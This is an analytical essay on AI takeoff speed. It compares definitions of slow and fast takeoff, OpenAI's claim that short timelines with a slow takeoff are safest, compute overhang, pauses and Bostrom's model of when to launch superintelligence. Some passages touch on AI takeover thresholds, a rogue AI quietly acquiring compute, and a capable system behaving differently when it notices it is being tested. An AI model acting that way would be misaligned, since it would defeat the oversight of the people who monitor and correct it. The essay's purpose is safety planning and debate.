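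Christiano's test can therefore go wrong in both directions. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies take years to deploy new AI widely. By the time a dangerous system exists, people have seen plenty of smaller failures and are alarmed. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, which counts as a fast takeoff under the test despite all the warning. In another scenario, a government takes over its country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outwits its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow even though the chance to intervene disappeared early on.

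Kokotajlo would rather call a takeoff slow to the extent that, shortly before the point of no return, people have had smaller accidents to learn from, the AI systems in use differ from one another, concern about the risk is widespread, many projects share in the progress, and the world has already become strange.

One reader objected to the history in Kokotajlo's argument. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output before industry, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. The world figures were about 0.09% and 0.18%. Growth in a leading country was thus already unusual by 1700, and someone watching that country would have noticed. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output and that the industrial revolution supported his case less than he had thought. This weakens the historical example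 more than the general argument, because a political takeover could still be quicker than building factories.

Another possible fix is to value AI's work differently. In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a commenter who describes the doubling test as his own raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly in cases close to the boundary. He adds that the result depends on how much AI research is worth compared with other mental work. If half of all AI labour goes into improving AI, progress could accelerate when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. Ordinary output figures would barely show this. He imagines alien accountants who value everything on Earth by its long-run prospects. They would notice the acceleration much sooner, and he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely by their measure. No such accounts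 exist, but the share prices of AI companies are a partial substitute. Kokotajlo considered share prices significantly better than world output, but still not a great measure.

Kokotajlo's own milestone, the point of no return, is harder to use than any of these. It may pass without anyone noticing. Its date also depends on how well people have prepared, since a government that can shut down a dangerous system has longer to act than one that can't. Fixing that date to compare preparation therefore assumes part of the answer. Kokotajlo accepts that the concept is imprecise, but would rather try to make it more precise than use a precise measure of the wrong thing.

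The choice of end point can change the result of a comparison. In the running example, the slow takeoff starts after two years, the fast one starts after three, and both reach superintelligence after four. Suppose the point of no return comes halfway through each takeoff, which is after three years in the slow world and three and a half in the fast one. If a year of preparation during takeoff counts as w years of preparation before it, preparation up to that point is 2 + w in the slow world and 3 + 0.5w in the fast one, so the slow takeoff gives more only if w is above 2. If we count all the way to superintelligence, w only has to be above 1.

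### From official concern to possible takeover

People who measure takeoff by the pace of AI research don't agree on a starting point either. Some start when AI has doubled the pace, and others start when it has made research ten times as fast. If the speedup doubles every year, the second group starts measuring about 2.3 years after the first.

A commenter in an online discussion of takeoff terms suggested choosing milestones for their use to governments. The period starts when AI is capable enough that senior officials realize AGI is approaching, and ends when a group of AI systems, acting together, is capable of taking over the world. Unprecedented government action is most likely during this period, so anyone planning for it needs to know how long the period will last.

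The first milestone depends partly on who is in office, and the second partly on how well institutions can fight back, as well as on AI itself. People who think even superintelligence couldn't take over would say the period never ends. The commenter admits that both dates are vague.

An awareness campaign could make the first date earlier without changing how AI develops. If officials start paying attention after one year instead of two, and takeover becomes possible after four, the period lasts three years instead of two. These are the same numbers as for the milder AGI at the start of this section, but here people have gained a year in which governments are paying attention. Whether an earlier start is good news depends on whether the world has changed or only the definition.

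### The same milestones in both worlds

Suppose the milder AGI arrives a year before transformative AI in the slow takeoff, and six months before it in the fast takeoff with the same end date. There are then two consistent ways to compare the worlds and one inconsistent way.

| Start milestone | S and D, slow takeoff | S and D, fast takeoff | Difference in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI in both | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 1 year |
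| Milder AGI in both | 1 and 3 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 years |
| Milder AGI in the slow world, transformative AI in the fast one | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 2 years |

In the last row, the difference between the takeoffs doubles, although neither world has changed. With w at 10, the slow world's preparation also rises from 22 to 31, while the fast world's stays at 13. This mistake is easy to make, because an optimist who expects a slow takeoff may well mean the milder AGI, while a pessimist who expects a fast one means something much stronger.

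Changing the start milestone in both worlds at once changes the numbers but does no such harm. In the comparison with the research requirement fixed, superintelligence arrives after four years in the slow world and five in the fast one. Suppose the gaps between the two kinds of AGI are the same as before. Counted from transformative AI, the fast takeoff is one year shorter and the break-even value of w is 2. Counted from the milder AGI, it is a year and a half shorter and the break-even value is about 1.67. But w is then an average that includes the time between the milder AGI and transformative AI. If that time is worth 1 a year and the later years are worth 2, the average is also 1.67 in both worlds, so the two worlds are equal in value from either start.

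The choice of end milestone also changes how long a takeoff appears to last. Davidson ends takeoff at full automation of cognitive work, and he estimates that superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year. A takeoff that lasts one year by his definition might therefore last nearly two if measured to superintelligence, which is about as long as a takeoff that another forecast puts at two years using that later endpoint. A comparison of a slow and a fast takeoff is fair only if it uses the same start and end milestones for both.

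## The claim that short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. In a passage that *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes, Sam Altman added that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. He thought AI companies would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. He also expected less of a compute overhang (computing power that already exists but isn't yet working on AI), which would probably make the takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to learn from real systems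 how to make AI safe, and everyone else more time to adapt.

Two people who didn't work at OpenAI wrote the post that quotes him. They didn't fully accept the claim but tried to state the strongest case for it. They argue that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, that it is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. Their case also depends on alignment being feasible on this path, which they said they understood least.

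Proponents of this claim use "slow takeoff" to mean one that is smooth as well as long. A long takeoff gives governments time to react once the danger is clear. Smoothness matters because developers hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next, which is more likely to work if the next generation is only slightly more capable. Proponents admit that a slow takeoff also lets more companies acquire powerful AI, but they think short timelines would partly offset this by keeping the few companies already ahead in the lead.

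Proponents of this claim concede that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be better. If the two-year takeoff in the running example began after ten years instead of two, people would have eight more years to prepare, however useful each year of the takeoff is. The case for hurrying therefore works only if bringing AGI forward causes a slower takeoff. In Davidson's model and in the AI Futures Project's simulations, early AI tended to go with a fast takeoff, but mostly because AGI was easier to build in those runs, and a company can't change how hard AGI is to build by hurrying.

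### Coordination now or later

Coordination is one possible link between short timelines and a slow takeoff, since companies that can agree to slow down at a critical moment can make the takeoff more gradual. In 2023 there were a handful of leading AI companies, all of them Western, and most of them acknowledged the danger. Training also took so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it. The authors thought these advantages might fade as profits attracted more companies and AI became cheaper to build.

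The field was already becoming more crowded. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and that obscure startups soon matched its image generator. By early 2025, OpenAI was answering questions about competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* reports. OpenAI's speed probably contributed to the crowding. Critics argued that ChatGPT drew competitors into a race. If they are right, the release that brought AGI closer also made an agreement harder to reach.

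Coordination could also become easier as the danger becomes more obvious, which the authors allow for in a footnote. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of how well its models learn to predict text, which gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, described this as a step towards a shared scientific basis for "future pacing efforts". Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive announced on the same day that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

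Two statements and a six-week delay are far short of an agreement. But if companies become willing to slow down when the danger seems close, they would feel the same pressure whether AGI came in 2027 or 2040. Short timelines would then help only by limiting how many companies have to agree.

### How unused chips shorten a takeoff

The other link is compute overhang. In the slow takeoff of the six-step example, four tenfold steps remain when transformative AI arrives, and they take two years. If developers use new chips as soon as factories deliver them, they have to wait for more chips and better algorithms before each step.

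Suppose instead that AI developers stay small while chips accumulate in data centres that do other work. When one developer builds transformative AI, the world already has a thousand times as much computing power as that system needed. The developer can take the next three steps as fast as it can rent the machines, say in three months. The last step takes the usual six months, so the takeoff lasts nine months instead of two years.

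This is why *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that a leading company might be wise to use up all the available overhang, even though that brings AGI closer. A moratorium on large training runs would instead add to the overhang.

Astral Codex Ten describes a related argument. If researchers look hard for better algorithms now, they will find most of the easy improvements, and further progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and conspicuous. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion, and people would probably notice a rogue AI ordering a giant computer from Nvidia. But if researchers leave the easy improvements undiscovered, an AI with an IQ of 200 might find them itself and reach the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000 without anyone noticing.

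### Chips, money and missing ideas

OpenAI's argument assumes that the overhang was small in 2023 and would grow. Some readers objected at the time that it was large and would shrink. Companies had only begun to raise their spending on AI, so AGI that arrived very early would have the most room to scale up.

Training runs still had a lot of room to grow in February 2023. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* reports that the computing power used to train AI models rose about a hundred-million-fold between 2010 and early 2024, or nearly fourfold a year. The 2025 update of Davidson's model used about the same rate. If that rate has held, the largest training runs now use about 200 times as much computing power as those of February 2023. That is a little over two of the four tenfold steps in the example's gap.

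But most of those chips didn't exist in 2023, and the existing ones were scarce. A company with AGI could have outbid other buyers for them, but it would have had to wait for factories to make most of the chips needed for the 200-fold increase. The objection is about computing power that money could eventually buy, while a sudden jump requires chips that already exist. If "overhang" means only existing chips, OpenAI was probably right that it was small in 2023.

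The second half of the assumption has held up less well. In an August 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, Altman said that building computing capacity for AI was fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. At that level of spending, another tenfold increase is much harder to finance than it was in 2023. As long as developers use new chips when they arrive, the later AGI comes, the less room there will be to increase spending. Davidson gave a similar reason for expecting a late takeoff to be slow.

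An overhang grows only if the use of chips for AI falls behind the supply, or if developers have plenty of chips but lack an important idea. OpenAI's argument is strongest in the second case. Suppose AGI needs a discovery that would have been enough with the hardware of February 2023. A developer who made that discovery today would have 200 times as much hardware to run it on. The extra hardware would take the developer straight through two of the four steps and part of a third, which would cut more than a year from a two-year takeoff. Making the discovery in 2023 would have avoided this jump.

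In 2024 Altman said AGI was "achievable with current hardware", a claim that Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, calls bold but largely meaningless. If Altman was right, AGI requires none of the computing power that companies have added since then, and all of it is available for the takeoff.

OpenAI's argument is hard to reconcile with its investment in chips. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion for chip production. Obsolete called this unlikely to succeed, but calculated that even 1% of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on semiconductor manufacturing equipment. It argued that more chips would bring AGI sooner and make the takeoff faster. A critic quoted in a discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* wrote that nobody can try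 to increase hardware investment by orders of magnitude and then argue that an overhang is dangerous.

One defence of the plan is that the most dangerous period is rapid catch-up growth, when developers suddenly start using resources they had neglected. Building and using chips early would leave less catching up to do. This works if chip production approaches its limits before the takeoff. But factories take years to build, and if their output arrives during the takeoff, it will make the takeoff shorter. Friar reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that the chip OpenAI designed for running models does more work per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. Chips like this affect how many copies of an AI can do research at once during a takeoff.

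Using every chip doesn't remove the danger of a jump either. An algorithm that is ten times as efficient gives companies ten times the effective compute on the machines they already have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks such gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Kanchwala) reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Finding better algorithms early may prevent some of these jumps, but buying more chips makes each jump larger, because the same improvement then applies to more hardware.

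### The price of a longer takeoff

Even if hurrying does lengthen the takeoff, it uses up time before the takeoff. Suppose it costs *a* years before the takeoff and adds *b* years during it. The added years are worth w · b years before the takeoff, so the trade pays when w · b is greater than a, or

w > a / b

This restates the break-even rule (w > 1 + k) from the comparison of start and end dates. It shows why *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says using up the overhang makes most sense if it brings AGI only slightly closer or lengthens the takeoff a lot.

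The post illustrates the trade with a drawing of two curves that reach the top at the same time. One shows a world that moves fast early and slowly later, and the other shows the reverse. Each year lost before the takeoff is therefore gained during it, so w only has to be above 1 for the trade to be worthwhile.

A commenter objected that the curves should not reach the top together, because a world that held back tools such as GPT-4 would lose their help with research. The commenter guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips, so developers who did nothing for six months while chips kept improving would fall only three months behind. The world would gain six months before the takeoff and lose three months during it, so w has to be above 2 for the loss to outweigh the gain. The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument. The authors describe a trade in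 which AGI comes sooner overall, and the commenter accepted that this could be worth it if time during the takeoff is valuable enough.

Christiano arrived at the same ratio in his reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture had argued that speeding up progress towards AGI is obviously bad for anyone who considers AGI a serious danger, and that only extreme circumstances could justify it. Christiano thought that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the whole timeline forward by only about half a year. Investment, chip progress and the training of new researchers all take time, and impressive AI speeds them up by less than a year. Losing a year now and getting half a year back later is an even trade if later years are worth twice as much.

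| Estimate | Time lost before the takeoff | Time gained during it | w must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's drawing | 1 year | 1 year | 1 |
| The commenter's guess | 6 months | 3 months | 2 |
| Christiano's guess | 1 year | 6 months | 2 |
| Davidson's trade-off | 5 years | 2 years | 2.5 |

Davidson's figure comes from changing the difficulty gap in his model, so it doesn't measure what a company could achieve by hurrying. The guesses are closer to the decision, but nobody has tested them. A researcher at AI Impacts replied to Christiano that the group had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress. The work was preliminary and unpublished, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. If the finding holds for AI, hurrying adds nothing to the takeoff, b is zero, and no value of w is high enough.

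Astral Codex Ten doubted that the trade would work in practice. AI companies would have to become much more careful as the stakes rose, instead of using their lead to release profitable products, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. If there is only a 50% chance that people get the extra takeoff time and use it well, the break-even value of w doubles, and Christiano's ratio would then require w to be above 4.

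The blog also gave an idea of how much time was at stake. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 it expected superintelligence in 2031. Suppose that hurrying caused the whole 12-year change and also made the takeoff b years longer. The time before the takeoff would have fallen by 12 + b years, so the trade would pay only if

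w · b > 12 + b

With w at 10, the takeoff would have to grow from three years to about four years and four months. With w at 2, it would have to grow to more than 15 years, which is impossible if superintelligence is eight years away. The example exaggerates how much time hurrying loses, because the blog thought Metaculus had overreacted, and part of the change probably came from forecasters learning that AGI was easier than they had believed. But it shows that a small gain in takeoff time can't make up for a large loss of time before takeoff unless w is very high.

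A company in the lead gives up less time now for each year it gains later. Suppose it is two years ahead of less careful competitors and can slow down by two years at some point without losing control of the pace. If it slows down now, safety researchers get two more years with today's AI. If it waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, they get two more years with much more informative systems. Waiting exchanges two early years for two later ones, so w only has to be above 1. But if the lead shrinks to six months while the company waits, w has to be above 4. OpenAI's early leads over its competitors lasted only a few months.

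### Arguments about the size of w

The first argument for a high w is that safety experiments are more useful when researchers can run them on more capable AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that alignment researchers in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful from industrial robot arms. Researchers in 2023 could study how to stop a chatbot from saying bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no AI could invent them. OpenAI reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

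Governments and the public may also prepare better once they have seen powerful AI. Governments often regulate in response to events, and they need time to draft, approve and enforce rules. People learn to live with AI by using it, and each generation of systems that isn't yet dangerous gives them more practice. A frightening accident might bring more researchers into alignment or persuade companies to stop racing, and it would help far more five years before superintelligence than five months before.

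The value of 10 for w is only a guess by one commenter, who thought the field had been almost stuck before GPT-3.5 and that better systems had since shown some of its early assumptions to be wrong. Christiano used a similar number more cautiously. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, but that the average difference was smaller, presumably because some early work is unusually useful.

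There are several reasons to expect a lower value. Alignment researchers told Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that they already had enough work to do with existing AI. They said more advanced models would help, but not overwhelmingly, and that they would rather understand the current ones before the next generation arrived. One of them said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each result builds on the last, so a late burst of money and attention can't speed it up much.

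Late experiments may also be harder to interpret. One critic argued that people can still test AI that is roughly as capable as they are, but that a much more capable system might notice the test and behave differently. If so, the last part of the takeoff could be worth less than the middle, and a single value of w would hide the difference.

Society may also adapt slowly even when the technology is available. Altman said in an August 2026 interview that after GPT-4 he had expected the software industry to change very quickly, and that he had underestimated how slowly people and companies change their habits. He still copied and pasted from his emails himself instead of having OpenAI's programming assistant do it. Huxiu reports that he still believes releasing AI and learning from incidents makes it safer than trying to work everything out in the laboratory. But his experience suggests that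 an extra year with powerful AI may produce less adaptation than OpenAI assumed in 2023.

The value of w also changes over time. When researchers have nothing to experiment on, each year before the takeoff is worth little and w is high. As AI improves, those years become more useful and w falls. This fits Christiano's view that faster progress was probably good until around GPT-3 and probably bad afterwards. He thought building GPT-3 in 2010 would have left the world better prepared, because developers would have used up more of the easy improvements by the 2020s, slowing progress. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind about faster progress being bad in 2023, if good safety work turned out to begin only with more dangerous systems.

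Once the takeoff starts, there is no time before it left to trade. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025, "The takeoff has started." If he was right, S is already zero, and hurrying can only exchange earlier parts of the takeoff for later ones. Earlier that year, he said a fast takeoff seemed "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", as Maginative reports. The slow takeoff that people would give up time for therefore looked less certain to him than it had in 2023. He may have changed his mind because he learned more about the technology, so his remark doesn't show that OpenAI's speed failed to slow the takeoff down.

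### Who can choose a takeoff speed?

Another objection in the discussion of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, whereas a company can more easily affect when AGI arrives. An author of the post agreed. OpenAI might therefore shorten the timeline and still get a fast takeoff, the combination that leaves the least time both before AGI arrives and during takeoff.

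Another commenter defended acceleration as a bet under uncertainty. The commenter guessed that if the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, humanity's chance of survival is 1% without acceleration and 0% with it. If overhangs largely determine takeoff speed and alignment is merely tricky, the commenter's guess was 5% without acceleration and 50% with it. If the two cases are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 3% without acceleration and 25% with it.

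The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the invented odds. With these numbers, even a 3% chance of being in the second world would justify hurrying. Suppose instead that acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 20% to 10% in the first world and raises it from 50% to 55% in the second. The average then falls from 35% to 32.5%, and going slower is better. Anyone making the bet has to argue that hurrying would help a lot in the second world, which is the same causal link the rest of the case depends on.

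### The case for long timelines with a fast takeoff

One participant in the 2023 debate tentatively considered the opposite combination, a long timeline with a fast takeoff, to be safest. This participant mainly feared that researchers wouldn't solve the technical problem in time and that competition would push companies to release unsafe AI. A long timeline gives researchers more years to work on the problem. A fast takeoff might reduce the danger from competition, because companies would have less time to race each other with systems that are already dangerous and very profitable. The participant granted, however, that a slow takeoff gives researchers more chances to test their solutions.

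A short timeline with a slow takeoff can score higher on the preparation formula even without the argument about racing. Compare a two-year takeoff that starts in two years with a six-month takeoff that starts in ten. Preparation is 2 + 2w in the first case and 10 + 0.5w in the second, so the first total is higher only if w is above about 5.3. If w is 10, as the commenter guesses, the totals are 22 and 15, but if w is 2, they are 6 and 11.

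A critic replied that a slow takeoff could reduce the pressure to race, because smaller accidents would give all the major companies and governments clearer evidence of the danger. Short timelines could also reduce it by giving China less chance to catch up. The participant agreed that both effects existed but doubted that better governance would outweigh the extra time for competition. American companies were then several years ahead of China but much closer to one another, so a race between companies seemed the more immediate problem.

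The two did agree that "slow takeoff" was too broad a description. Slowing AI down just before it becomes very dangerous seems much more valuable than slowing it down earlier. A company that spends heavily today to avoid a later jump might stretch out only the early part of the takeoff, when AI is useful but not yet very dangerous, and leave the last part as fast as before. The longer takeoff would then contain few of the years that justify a high w.

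## Delaying AI before the takeoff or during it

People deciding whether to delay AI can estimate the start and end dates each option leads to and compare the preparation that results, so they don't need to choose which date to hold fixed. In the running example, the slow takeoff starts in two years and ends in four. Suppose a government could stop AI development for one year, either now or after transformative AI arrives, and that work would then resume exactly where it left off.

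| | S | D | E | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 2w |
| One-year pause now | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 + 2w |
| One-year pause during the takeoff | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 + 3w |

A pause now delays both the start and the end of the takeoff, while a pause during the takeoff delays only the end, because the takeoff has already started. The decision whether to pause during the takeoff therefore calls for the fixed-start comparison, in which the pause adds w years' worth of preparation. The choice between the two pauses calls for the fixed-end comparison, because superintelligence arrives in year five either way. The later pause is better if w is above 1.

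### What an early pause costs later

After a pause, work rarely resumes exactly where it left off. The commenter who criticised the drawing of the two curves guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten the later takeoff by three months. If a year during takeoff is worth w years now, that guess implies a net gain of 0.5 − 0.25w years, so the pause helps only if w is below 2.

The answer depends heavily on the three months. The table shows the same six-month pause with three different costs.

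| Takeoff time lost | S | D | E | Preparation | The pause pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 + 2w | always |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 1.75 | 4.25 | 2.5 + 1.75w | w is below 2 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 + 1.5w | w is below 1 |

When w is 10, preparation without a pause is 22. A pause that takes away no time later on raises it to 22.5, one that takes away three months lowers it to 20, and one that takes away the full six months lowers it to 17.5.

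A pause shortens later AI development only slightly if it stops everything that feeds into AI, including chip production. If it bans only large training runs, it shortens later development by nearly the length of the pause, because algorithms keep improving and the compute overhang grows, so developers could catch up almost completely.

The commenter assumed that developers would catch up during the takeoff, but if the takeoff is still years away, they might catch up before it begins. A six-month pause would then delay both the start and the end by three months and leave the length of the takeoff unchanged. That is a small gain for any value of w, so the objection is strongest against a pause shortly before the takeoff.

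### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models the timing of a pause and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could stop people from ageing. Remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400, based on everyone always dying at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

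Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In his simplest model, p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. After t years the risk is

p(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 a year after a successful one. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

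t = (1/r) · ln( p₀ · (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. At that date, another year of waiting would reduce the risk by just enough to make up for the people who would die during the year. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, this happens when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Someone who starts at 20% should wait eight months, and someone who starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years. If safety work removes half of the risk each year, the threshold is about 3%, and a starting risk of 50% calls for a wait of 3.9 years. But if it removes only 0.1% a year, the model launches immediately even at a risk of 80%, since waiting would achieve so little. (One of the paper's published figures is wrong. As a reader noticed in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the formula gives a wait of 31.4 years, not 14.3, when the risk is 95% and safety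 work removes 1% of it a year.)

The more elaborate version has two phases. Phase 1 runs from today until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment. Phase 1 corresponds roughly to S and Phase 2 to D, although in this model the takeoff lasts only as long as people choose to wait. Bostrom expects Phase 1 to be harder to change, because it depends on technical difficulty and investment driven by competition.

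He assumes a burst of safety progress at the start of Phase 2, a "safety windfall", because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. Progress slows as the easiest problems run out. If we measure preparation by the proportional fall in risk, we can calculate w for each part of the pause from his assumed rates.

| Part of the pause | Risk removed, per year | w if Phase 1 removes 5% a year | w if Phase 1 removes 10% a year |
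|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 23 | 11 |
| Next year | 25% | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Next 5 years | same as in Phase 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After that | 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If Phase 1 removes 5% of the risk a year, w averages nearly 10 over the first 16 months. This is close to the guess of the commenter who valued takeoff time at ten times ordinary time, but it does not confirm that guess, because these rates are also assumptions. The table does show why a single value of w can mislead. A four-month pause and a ten-year pause have very different average values, even if they begin on the same day.

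### His optimal delays

To find the best pause, Bostrom also assumes that people discount the future by 3% a year, that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. The table uses his scenario in which AGI is five years away by default and safety work before then removes 5% of the risk a year. The waits come from the paper, and the remaining risks follow from its assumed rates.

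| Risk if launched today | Best S + D if AGI takes 5 years | Risk left at launch | Best S + D if people can hurry | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 + 0.3 years | 2.7% | 0 + 0.3 years | 3.5% |
| 20% | 5 + 0.8 years | 9% | 0 + 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 5 + 1.3 years | 20% | 0 + 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 5 + 2.2 years | 31% | 5 + 2.2 years | 31% |
| 95% | 5 + 5 years | 32% | 5 + 5 years | 32% |

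If the risk is 1%, it is best not to pause at all. If AGI is 20 years away and the risk falls by 10% a year during Phase 1, the best pause is never longer than 3.6 months, because most of the risk is gone before AGI arrives.

If people can also speed up development, and the risk today is 50% or less, the best plan in the model is to skip Phase 1 entirely. A year of waiting leads to the same number of deaths in either phase, so it is better to wait when waiting reduces the risk most. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

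At 50%, hurrying raises the chance that everyone dies from 20% to 26%. Hurrying is still the better choice in the model because about 12% of the people alive today would die during the five-year wait, and because later benefits are discounted. At 80%, hurrying is no longer better in this scenario, and the best total wait is 7.2 years. The best total wait is also 7.2 years if AGI is 10 or 20 years away by default, so in those cases it is still better to speed AGI up. Someone who considers the danger very high can therefore accept all of these assumptions and still reject "swift to harbor" when AGI is close.

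The equations leave out the takeoff time lost to an early pause. In this model, adding a year to Phase 1 does not reduce the safety windfall in Phase 2. Compute overhang appears only in a separate list of ways a pause could backfire. Including it in the equations would strengthen the case for pausing late.

Other changes mainly affect how long Phase 2 should last. In the five-year scenario with a risk of 80%, the best pause falls from 2.2 years to 1.3 if dangers from AI double the death rate before the launch. If medicine instead cuts deaths to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause rises to 7.4 years, or to 22 if people also discount the future by only 1.5% a year.

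A fixed pause is also worse than one that responds to evidence. Bostrom added crude safety tests that riskier systems fail more often, and assumed nobody knew the initial risk. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowered the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In one scenario where AGI was already available, testing shortened the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raised the risk, because systems that passed their tests could launch sooner. Such tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

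### Counting only people alive today

The model counts only the interests of people alive now, so it leaves out the loss of future generations, which was the main reason to fear extinction in Bostrom's own earlier work. He says he left that analysis for later and that the paper alone doesn't support any particular policy.

Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even people alive today want things the calculation ignores, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth, but that it might deserve some weight in a "moral parliament" of different views. He thought concern for children roughly balanced concern for ageing parents, and agreed that wanting the world to continue needed a separate analysis.

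Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that real governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but one can care much less about future people than about present ones and still regard extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

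A little concern for future generations changes the results a lot. One reader reran the simplest model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to help those generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. The formula implies that this lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, while people alive now could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

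Critics also said the model neglects other ways to save lives, such as research on ageing or preserving people's bodies at very low temperatures until medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer. He added that AI short of superintelligence might help slow ageing, which would be another reason to pause late.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström criticised the paper for not discussing consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. Bostrom had replied to a similar point from Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves open whether anyone may act on the result.

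The assumed safety windfall doesn't depend on whose lives count, so someone who cares about future generations could use the same rates and choose a longer total wait. They should still put the first 16 months of the delay after AGI arrives. The next five years would do as much good before AGI as after it. Any further delay should come before AGI, because a pause after AGI would by then be removing only 2% of the risk a year. On these assumptions, someone who wants to delay superintelligence by 20 years should want most of the delay to come before the takeoff.

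### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they did not ask for a slowdown now. The letter would therefore not move either date by itself, but it would make it easier to move E later, or both S and E if governments used the tools before the takeoff.

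Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He expected progress to seem fast even with this slowdown.

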